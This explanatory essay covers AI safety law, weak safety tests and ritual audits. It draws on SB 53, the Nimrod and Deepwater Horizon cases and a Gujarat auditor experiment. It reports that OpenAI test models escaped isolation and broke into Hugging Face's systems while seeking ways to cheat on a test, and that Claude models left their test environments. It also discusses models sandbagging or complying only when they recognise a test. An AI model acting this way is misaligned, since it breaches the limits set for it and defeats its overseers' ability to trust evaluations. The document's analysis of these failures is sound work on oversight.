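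Outsiders can see little of what AI companies do, partly because the companies control access. The companies' work leaves records on their own computers, whereas an inspector of small farms has to visit remote places and may find no records. An evaluator with access to the companies' records could observe a lot without imposing uniform practices. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, according to the opinion newsletter *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*.

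The trade-off is most worrying where companies have to judge whether a model is dangerous, because the science is unsettled and a fixed test may soon be out of date. It is a weaker objection to strict rules on securing model weights or reporting break-ins. California mostly avoids uniform rules by letting companies write their own frameworks. Wijen's theory suggests that this will make companies more likely to comply only on paper.

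One of the three ways Wijen offers to reduce the trade-off is for rule-writers to map a rule's indirect effects before adopting it, using simulations and scenarios. This would catch some obvious mistakes, but a reliable simulation requires knowledge of cause and effect that an opaque field lacks.

They can also encourage people to share the goal, by screening applicants, training them and letting them learn from one another. People who care about the goal need fewer rules and can be trusted with more freedom. Screening is possible for a voluntary label, which can turn applicants away, but a state cannot exempt an AI company from a safety law because its executives seem insincere. Wijen himself says it would be naive to expect people who joined only for the benefits to come to share the goal.

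The remaining idea combines a few universal principles with separate rules for different circumstances. AI could have one set of rules for models being tested and another for models being sold. Deciding which rules apply would be difficult, because every new category gives companies another boundary to argue about, as xAI did over coding models. Somebody other than the company would have to classify the model before its release.

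### The July 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models were working with reduced safeguards and looking for information that would help them cheat on the test, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that Anthropic disclosed its Claude models had also left their testing environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations.

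Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident.

| What SB 53 counts | How the Hugging Face break-in compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | The models entered another company's systems; news reports describe no theft of OpenAI's weights and no injuries |
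| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | News reports describe nothing near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of the models, but news reports describe no injuries |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

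The clause on deception comes closest to applying, since it does not require an injury and the models did get around OpenAI's controls. It has an exception for tests "designed" to make a model deceive its developer, but that may not cover the break-in, which happened during a test of hacking ability. A prosecutor would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI, which is different from escaping, and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state's conclusion is a reasonable reading of the law, though a lawyer could argue against it.

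Whether the law missed its purpose depends on what that purpose was. A defender could say that SB 53 deals with catastrophes and that officials would learn little from a flood of minor reports. However, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented it as a transparency requirement built on the principle of "trust, but verify" in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Under such a law, officials should not have to rely on a company's goodwill to learn that its models have escaped and attacked another business. In this case they did, since *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed the event though no disclosure rule required it to. A company could follow the incident rule exactly and tell the state nothing, which is means–ends decoupling in the law itself.

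The case only partly supports Wijen. A precise definition made it easy to decide that OpenAI owed no report, and a vaguer one might have left room for dispute. But legislators could have written an equally precise rule covering any model that breaks into an outsider's systems. They set the threshold for harm too high, and they can lower it without making the law less clear.

Wiener blames Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of the original draft, SB 1047. He told Pho that Newsom should have accepted that bill instead of later signing a narrower law. SB 1047 would have treated a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a reportable incident if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It required no injury, so the July events would probably have been easier to bring within the law, although OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk. The bill also originally contained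 a section on third-party audits, which SB 53 left out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

On 4 September, Wiener and two legislators from New York and Illinois asked the leading AI companies to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify. They said the pact should not replace government action.

OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger protections against models getting around a company's internal security. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

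The proposal would fill much of the gap, because it covers models before release and applies even if no one is hurt. But the quoted definition follows the July events so closely that it would exclude a model that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing confidential information. OpenAI's wording would also have companies monitor for incidents without spelling out a duty to report them, and the state would learn nothing from monitoring alone. A better amendment would require companies to report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to an outside system, whatever it does there, and would let officials add new kinds of incident as models change.

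OpenAI is also rewriting its own safety rules because of the escape, Constantin reports. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that Newsom signed two bills in September that create a state framework for independent AI auditing. An auditing requirement does not by itself change which incidents a company has to report. The newsletter argues that audits, incident reports and testing standards would not fix the engineering failures behind the break-in, such as the weak isolation of the test environment. That goes too far, since an auditor could examine how a company isolates its tests, and an incident report could lead the company to improve that isolation. But an audit could still miss weak isolation if the auditor checks only that the company has an isolation policy, and never whether a model can get out.

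## Evidence that could not have changed the judgement

An audit that checks only for an isolation policy will clear an AI company whether or not its models can escape. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, call this kind of safety work probatively blind, because it gives people confidence out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. The probative value of a piece of evidence is how far it should change a reasonable person's belief about whether a system is safe.

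For example, GS Yuasa, which made the batteries for Boeing's 787-8 airliner, inspected each one with a CT scanner for stray debris and wrinkled windings, and rejected fewer than 1%. In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a parked 787, and nine days later another failed in flight and forced an emergency landing. Investigators found that the scanners' resolution was too coarse to show debris or wrinkles, and they found numerous defects when they took apart batteries from aircraft in service. A defective battery would have produced the same clean scan as a sound one, so a clean scan was not evidence that a battery was sound. GS Yuasa could have discovered this by scanning a battery it knew had wrinkled windings.

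A technique that is useful on one occasion can fail to reveal a problem on another. GS Yuasa also drove a steel nail through a cell to see whether a short circuit would spread to its neighbours, and concluded from a single documented test that it would not. But the company had tested a development unit, below the battery's maximum operating temperature, in a setup that did not fully match the aircraft. The later safety assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours, but both incidents happened within the first 52,000 flight hours.

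Rae and Alexander identify probative blindness partly by the lack of change in an organization's beliefs about safety. But a good test also leaves beliefs much as they were when it confirms what people already had reason to expect. They avoid this problem in their study by looking only at safety work connected to causes of later accidents, where there was something to find. For a system that has not failed, it is better to ask how likely the test would have been to expose a danger if there had been one.

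### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows why that question matters. In words, the chance that a model is dangerous after it passes a test is the share of all passes that come from dangerous models. It depends on how common dangerous models were to begin with and on how often dangerous and safe models pass. If D means that the model is dangerous and S that it is safe, then:

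P(D | pass) = P(pass | D) × P(D) / [P(pass | D) × P(D) + P(pass | S) × P(S)]

P(D) is the chance of danger before the test, and P(pass | D) is the chance that a dangerous model passes.

In an invented example, a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before any testing, so out of 1,000 such models 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. A weak test passes 95% of the safe models and 80% of the dangerous ones, which is 760 safe models and 160 dangerous ones. About 17% of the 920 models that pass are therefore dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance of danger by less than three percentage points.

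Suppose a sharper test still passes 95% of safe models but only 10% of dangerous ones. Then 20 of the 780 models that pass are dangerous, or about 2.6%.

| Invented example, starting from a 20% chance of danger | Weak test | Sharper test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 80% | 10% |
| Safe models that pass | 95% | 95% |
| Chance of danger after a pass | about 17% | about 2.6% |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 50% | about 82% |

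The weak test is still worth running. Only 80 of the 1,000 models fail it, but 40 of those are dangerous, so a fail raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 50%. That would give a company good reason to stop and investigate. The company would be wrong, though, to cite a pass as a reason for confidence. Reporting the test is not ceremonial if a fail would have stopped the launch, but a pass gives readers very little reason to trust the model.

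Nobody knows the true starting chance for a new AI model, so this calculation cannot produce a real risk figure. But the difference between the tests does not depend on the starting chance. For example, a starting chance of 50% falls to about 46% after a pass on the weak test and to below 10% after a pass on the sharper one.

Running many weak tests helps little if they all miss the same danger. If ten weak tests made their mistakes independently, a model that passed all ten would have only about a 4% chance of being dangerous. But ten multiple-choice tests may all miss a model that is good at practical laboratory advice, and then the tenth pass adds almost nothing to the first. Something similar happened with the 787's battery, where everyone's confidence rested on a small number of inadequate tests. The contractor Thales used GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis, Boeing used Thales's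 analysis, and government inspectors then reviewed a battery that three companies had already found safe.

### Bad results that people explain away

How much people can learn from a test also depends on what they do when the result is bad. On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, tested whether the cement at the bottom of a well was holding back the oil and gas. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe and watched whether it stayed down, as it would if the cement was sound.

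The drill pipe pressure rose on three attempts. The crew decided that fluid in the surrounding pipe must be squeezing the drill pipe, which they called the "bladder effect", and repeated the test on a smaller pipe. The pressure there stayed low while the drill pipe remained at high pressure. They should have concluded that the cement had failed, but they counted the test as a pass. The well blew out that day, killing 11 people and causing one of the largest oil spills in history.

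This test did reveal the danger. But a crew that keeps changing the test until it gets a good result will eventually pass almost any well, so the pass meant as little as the clean battery scan. Similarly, the first three laboratory tests of the cement had shown that the mixture was unstable, but staff blamed problems with the tests. The fourth test finished only after the cement was in the well.

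There is a case for repeating a test, since tests do go wrong and the crew had not managed to reduce the pressure fully on the first attempt. But people tend to look for mistakes only when they dislike the result. Deciding in advance what counts as a fail and checking good results as thoroughly as bad ones both make this harder.

Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that make blindness more likely, including a strong prior belief that the system is safe, a definition of success as finding no problems, and a lack of time or money to fix whatever the test finds. Their evidence is four thoroughly investigated accidents and incidents, viewed in hindsight, and they accepted the investigators' accounts of the causes. The study has no comparison group of projects that went well, so it cannot show how much any condition raises the risk. Rae and Alexander present the seven as hypotheses, and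 the presence of one is a reason to examine a test more closely.

### Fantasy documents

BP had also given the US government a plan for responding to a large spill in the Gulf. The plan is a good example of what the sociologist Lee Clarke called a fantasy document in *Mission Improbable* (1999). Clarke studied plans for disasters that organizations had little or no experience of controlling, such as enormous oil spills, the evacuation of Long Island after a nuclear accident, and nuclear war. He argued that these plans serve mainly to persuade people that experts have the danger under control. Planners often do this by treating an unfamiliar disaster as a bigger version of a familiar one. For example, a company that has cleaned up small spills can plan for a spill of any size by adding more boats and floating barriers on paper. The planners need not be lying, since they may believe the plan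 themselves.

BP claimed in its plan that it and its contractors could remove nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, several times what the well released on an average day. The well released about 4.9 million barrels over 87 days, and skimming vessels recovered about 3% of that total.

*Deep Water* (2011), the report of the government's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, describes BP's oil spill response plan. The plan listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions as local wildlife, although none live in the Gulf, because BP had copied material from government websites without checking that it applied there. It named a scientist who had died several years earlier as a wildlife expert. It used identical words to describe the shoreline effects of worst-case discharges ranging from about 28,000 to 250,000 barrels. The regulator approved the plan, along with almost identical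 ones from four other oil companies.

The walruses drew the most ridicule, but they were not the main problem, since correcting the wildlife list would not have helped BP collect more oil. They are mainly evidence that nobody had read the plan intending to use it. The plan still had some value, because a response needs contracts and telephone numbers even when it cannot collect most of the oil.

When a regulator relies on an oil company's spill plan to allow drilling, it is using the plan as evidence. The plan is very weak evidence, because the company would have submitted much the same document whether or not it could control a large spill. A realistic exercise at sea would tell the regulator more, because the company might fail it. An AI company's plan to contain an escaped model is weak evidence for the same reason if its staff have never rehearsed it.

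### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British military reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Most likely, fuel overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, collected in a bay in the fuselage and ignited on a hot-air duct. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic system to put it out. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

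The danger went back decades. The manufacturers installed the duct in about 1969, added to the hot-air system in about 1979, and fitted permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The Ministry of Defence had a good opportunity to find the problem when it commissioned a safety case (a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use). The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

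The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how they missed it. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". It left hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air duct, both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's project team did not read BAE's reports carefully before accepting them. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of them.

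The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader later said the team had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

The safety case differed from the battery scans because it recorded the fatal hazard. The chance to act on that hazard was lost afterwards. The people responsible could approve the work with the hazard unresolved and then close it by giving it a mild label, so almost any aircraft could have been certified.

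Haddon-Cave put much of this down to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Thirty years without such a fire rules out a design that catches fire every few months. It is much weaker evidence about a fire that needs several unusual things to happen at once, or about an ageing aircraft that the air force was using more heavily than before. Earlier warnings included fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s and a hot-air duct that ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

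The failure may have had causes other than blindness. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, describes a ministry under severe financial pressure, whose logistics organization was trying to cut its output costs by 20% while the safety case was being written. A team with more time and experienced staff might have followed the same procedures and dealt with H73. If BAE deliberately kept quiet about the open hazards, as Haddon-Cave found, then part of the failure was concealment, which a better method of analysis would not have prevented.

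### Safety cases written to find hazards

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of XV230. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a talk to nuclear engineers years later, Haddon-Cave (2017) called safety cases "invaluable" but criticized the way the armed forces had produced them. Outside consultants wrote long documents about equipment they might never have seen, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in its safety case, and very few knew it existed.

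Haddon-Cave recommended that the armed forces write their own safety cases, with a major role for crews and maintenance staff, and keep them short enough to use. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would set out to manage dangers instead of assuming safety. He shared the concerns of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, who thought a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they are not. Kelly had also warned that many teams have someone to build the argument but nobody with the skill to find its flaws.

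Calling the safety case a "risk case" would not have saved XV230, because the project team could still have rated H73 "Tolerable". Rae and Alexander thought that renaming a common practice would cause confusion, though they agreed that it matters whether people set out to find problems. A rule against signing off a safety case while a potentially catastrophic hazard remains open would have made more difference, provided that someone outside the project also had to agree to any downgrading.

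The evidence that staff should help write safety cases comes largely from testimony. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a railway inspector said that using outside consultants was "completely ineffective", and senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. After the Nimrod review, the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently. DE&S, the ministry's equipment organization, credits the review with far-reaching improvements, but this is the ministry's assessment of its own reforms.

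A system does not count as safe just because a search has not yet found a hazard. In 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. NASA's managers required engineers to prove that the strike was dangerous, but nobody passed on the engineers' request for images that would have made their damage estimate less uncertain. The shuttle broke up on its return. The managers should have asked for evidence that it was safe to land, and treated the lack of good images as a reason for concern.

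### AI test reports that do not define a bad result

When an AI company clears a model in its system card, it makes a short safety case that the model is not too dangerous because its test results were low enough. To judge that argument, a reader has to know which results would have been too high. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not say which results those would be.

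OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these scores put the model just below the threshold, or what scores would have put it above. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro on biology with six multiple-choice tests and no comparison with human performance. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones its conclusion depended on. Stein-Perlman thought DeepMind's hacking scores did look low enough to suggest safety, although the company had not published its thresholds.

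Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimate their models by testing them without useful tools or with only one attempt at each task. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. He believed Meta's model was not dangerous, so the company had reached the right conclusion from tests that did not support it. If Meta had tested a dangerous model in the same way, it might have got the same low score. DeepMind's score on a test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he had picked striking examples because companies publish too little for a systematic study.

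The companies sometimes give a partial answer. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a set of AI research tasks, although METR had earlier got 0.51 with an older Claude model. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic had done less to draw out the model's abilities, but accepted that there might be a good reason and asked the company to give it.

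A reader who commented on his article defended high thresholds by arguing that models can answer test questions better than experts and still fail at real projects, because they lack long-term memory and do not keep learning as they work. This reasonably explains how a model could score well and be harmless. But once a model beats the experts, the company can no longer use that test to show the model is safe. The company's case then depends on the claim about memory and learning, which it should state and test.

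Anthropic recognized this problem with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, saying the model did so well on LAB-Bench that the benchmark could no longer rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's report on Claude 4 did not repeat the warning or mention the earlier one.

### Three reports against a common checklist

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, made a more systematic comparison of the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. They used STREAM, a checklist of what a company should disclose about its chemical and biological tests so that outsiders can interpret the results. Two of them independently assessed most of the tests, then all three settled disagreements.

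Of the 23 criteria summarized, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, often where the others fell short. No report met any of the other seven. No report included an example question, described in full how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or specified concrete results that would have changed its conclusions.

One example shows how the choice of test format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI tested o3 on solving problems in virology laboratories, using questions with one correct answer each. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, later used the harder version it recommends, in which a model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have reached the limit of what it could measure, and a company relying on it could have concluded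 that a more capable model was no more dangerous than its predecessor.

Like the scores for the White House commitments, these findings cover only what companies disclosed. Even so, outsiders cannot tell how often a dangerous model would have passed, so the published result is weak evidence to them. The comparison covers only three reports, all published before STREAM existed, from companies that were already among the most open. The three researchers had also helped write the standard, and they accept that others might score the reports differently.

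Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing them. They also credit the companies with some good practices. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally before it tests a model, and Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual tests. The researchers accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together rather than follow a fixed rule. They suggest that it publish in advance what kinds of results would worry it, while remaining free to revise those criteria. This would be a useful compromise because, although a company could still explain away a bad result, readers would see that it had changed its mind after the results came in.

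The researchers had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time. By August 2025, Stein-Perlman had reported that companies were starting to rely on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, instead of claiming that their models lacked dangerous abilities. This is an improvement because a company that assumes its model is dangerous doesn't need a weak test to show otherwise, though it does need good evidence that its safeguards work. A team that tries only a few obvious ways around a filter could create the same false confidence as a poor biology test.

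### The chance that a test misses the danger

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, found a similar weakness in five companies' safety frameworks. A test result shows the least that a model can do, since users may later find ways to make it do more. The frameworks often treated results as the most it could do, and did not adequately allow for tests that miss a danger. To make the point, the authors added words such as "we believe" to the companies' sentences, so that a standard "appropriate for all of our current models" became one that the company believed was appropriate. They do credit Anthropic with acknowledging that no test reveals everything a model can do.

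They want companies to publish numerical estimates of risk, including the risk of failing to detect a dangerous ability. The three wrote for a series by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe superintelligent AI would most likely lead to disaster, so they start with a much higher estimate of danger than the companies do. The invented example shows that their point about missed dangers holds whatever the starting estimate. A fair objection is that nobody could calculate these numbers reliably, and a precise-looking guess might create false confidence.

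A company could still partly measure whether its testers can detect hidden dangerous abilities. It could train a model to have such an ability and hide it, give the model to testers who do not know this, and see whether they find out. The result would apply only to abilities hidden in that particular way, but testers who missed the planted ability would have reason to trust their previous passing results less.

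Models may also recognize that they are being tested. By 2026, developers and outside testers had reported that models sometimes remark in their written reasoning that a task looks like a test. In a test of ability, a model that notices this might deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Collman and colleagues expect highly capable models to be able to do this. In a test of behaviour, a model might follow the rules only because it has noticed the test. Recognition does not prove that either has happened, since a model can notice a test and act as it otherwise would, or even behave worse if it concludes that nobody will get hurt.

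If half of the dangerous models in the invented example recognized the sharper test and passed it as often as safe models do, 105 of the 200 dangerous models would pass instead of 20, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous would rise from 2.6% to about 12%. The test would be unchanged, so unless the company investigated what the models recognized, it would go on treating a pass as strong evidence.

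Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, but a model may recognize a test without any sign of this in its reasoning. They can also make tests more realistic, or compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. If it follows the rules only in tests, its test results are poor evidence of safety. The company can make this comparison only once people are using the model, so it is safest to begin with limited internal use under close monitoring, while it can still withdraw the model easily.

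## Audits that reassure without checking

A company that designs, runs and grades its own safety tests can mislead itself as well as its readers. The usual remedy is an audit, in which an outsider checks the company's claims. But an auditor can also give false assurance, and readers may believe it more readily because the auditor seems independent.

### Power's argument

The best-known account of how this happens is *The Audit Society* (1999, first published in 1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power. Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services because politicians wanted more accountability and control. Power argued that they expected more of audits than audits could deliver.

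An auditor can check a hospital's management system, but cannot watch every operation and usually could not judge one anyway. The auditor can confirm that the hospital has a procedure for reviewing surgical errors, that somebody is responsible for it, and that the committee met and kept minutes, even if surgeons there keep making the same mistake.

Organizations prepare for this kind of checking by setting up control systems and reporting lines that outsiders can inspect. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) places this process at the centre of the spread of auditing. One possible result is decoupling, in which a few people produce records for the auditor while everyone else works as before. The other is what Power called colonization, in which staff reorganize their work around the audit and start to do whatever scores well.

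British universities, for example, have to report on the social and economic impact of their research. If a department hired someone to write impressive case studies but left its research unchanged, that would be decoupling. If its researchers started choosing projects whose impact is easy to document, that would be colonization. Either could happen at an AI company. A compliance team might keep minutes of safety meetings while the company's leaders decide on launches elsewhere, or testers might replace open-ended probing of a model, which leaves untidy records, with tests that produce a clean score.

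Colonization is not always bad. Power accepts that accounting for something can make an organization take it seriously, and cites the argument that the cost of a patient's care became a fact hospitals could act on only once accountants recorded it. Similarly, a safety team with a count of near misses may win arguments it would lose if it could report only a general feeling of unease. Whether an audit helps or harms depends on how well the things it records match what matters.

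*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) takes up three criticisms of *The Audit Society*. Critics said that the book concentrated on the United Kingdom, that it did not explain how the effects of auditing persist and change, and that it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means picking cases because they show the outcome in question. Someone who studies only audits that went wrong can describe how they fail, but cannot say whether 5% or 95% of audits do.

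Power answers with his model of the audit trail, the chain of records that connects an organization's activity to its final report. People who have to produce these records repeatedly come to treat them as the facts about performance, even if they know how much the records leave out, and then extend the same habits to new areas. The model fills the gap about how auditing spreads, but it does much less to answer the complaint about the choice of cases, because it explains how ritual audits take hold without showing how many there are.

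### What safety auditors ask companies to fix

Safety engineers have made similar complaints about audits of dangerous industrial sites. Allford, in *The process safety audit*, notes that auditing drew explicit criticism after two disasters in 2005, at Texas City in the United States and the Buncefield oil depot in England. This evidence has the same weakness that critics found in Power's book, because investigators examine a site's audits closely only after an explosion.

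Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Drew Rae avoided this problem in *Audit masquerade* (2024) by starting from audits instead of accidents. They coded the corrective actions that safety auditors told organizations to take, and found that these dealt more with paperwork than with physical hazards. The Safety of Work, a podcast on safety research, gives the paper's subtitle as "How audits provide comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems".

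An audit can produce a long list of paperwork findings and still be useful. A missing permit may mean that nobody tested a tank for gas before a welder climbed in, and a site that has already dealt with its hazards would have little but paperwork left to correct. Hutchinson also had a personal reason to doubt the value of this work, since he told the podcast that he had become disillusioned with how much of it he had to do. To find out what the auditors missed, researchers would need to measure the hazards at the same sites independently.

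### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had such a measurement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), which reports a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an annual audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

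On paper, the system had strong safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Factory owners sued unsuccessfully to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator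 did nothing with them.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central pool instead of letting the plants pay them. The fee was 45,000 rupees whatever the auditor reported, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
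- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings. These visits, which the researchers called backchecks, were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit.
- In the second year they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

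Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had not been warned that anyone might repeat their readings. The researchers could then compare the readings auditors reported with those the colleges took at the same chimney or outlet.

The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and that 73% were in the narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that band.

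The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the colleges' readings did not, as they would have if plants had cut pollution just enough to comply. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors did. Auditors who wrote down a safe number without measuring would produce this pattern, because they would miss the cleanest plants as well as the dirtiest. Some plants may have cleaned up for the auditor's visit, since they knew the date in advance, but that cannot explain why the auditors recorded fewer very low readings.

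The table gives the results near the end of the experiment. The first two rows cover eight air and water pollutants together, and the new system's figures in those rows are calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
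| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, though the last two rows suggest that some false reporting continued. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied. These firms could evidently do honest work when they had a reason to, so the improvement was not simply a result of better auditors volunteering for the new system.

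These figures also give a rough idea of how informative a pass was. If auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, a pass under the old system lowered the chance that a reading was really over the limit from about 44% to 34%. Under the new system, it lowered the chance from about 38% to 8%. The old audits were like the weak test in the invented example of AI models, which most dangerous models passed.

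About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. Part of the overall difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and limiting their influence reduces it to 0.14.

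Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had the utilities cut off at least once at about one plant in ten. Honest audits would probably have reduced air and water pollution less if the plants had not believed that the regulator might act on them.

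Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central pool, the backchecks or the accuracy bonus. The bonus may have mattered, because the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when the bonus began at the start of the second year. But the researchers did not introduce the bonus at random, and something else may have changed at the same time.

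They also doubted that the parts would work alone. A plant that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if the fee is fixed. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe. An auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of the measurements will be tempted to invent them, no matter how the regulator assigned the job.

In January 2015 the regulator reformed the system based on these findings, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study. The new guidelines provided for random assignment and a second check on auditors' work. The experiment does not show how well those two changes work without a fixed fee and a bonus for accuracy.

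### New York City's audits of hiring software

The auditors in Gujarat knew which plants they had to visit and what the legal limits were. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is much less specific about what must be audited and what results are acceptable. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants must have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tools. The auditor calculates how often each tool selects people from different groups, but the law sets no limit on the gap between them.

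For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the disclosures required by Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their own tool does that. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell which it is.

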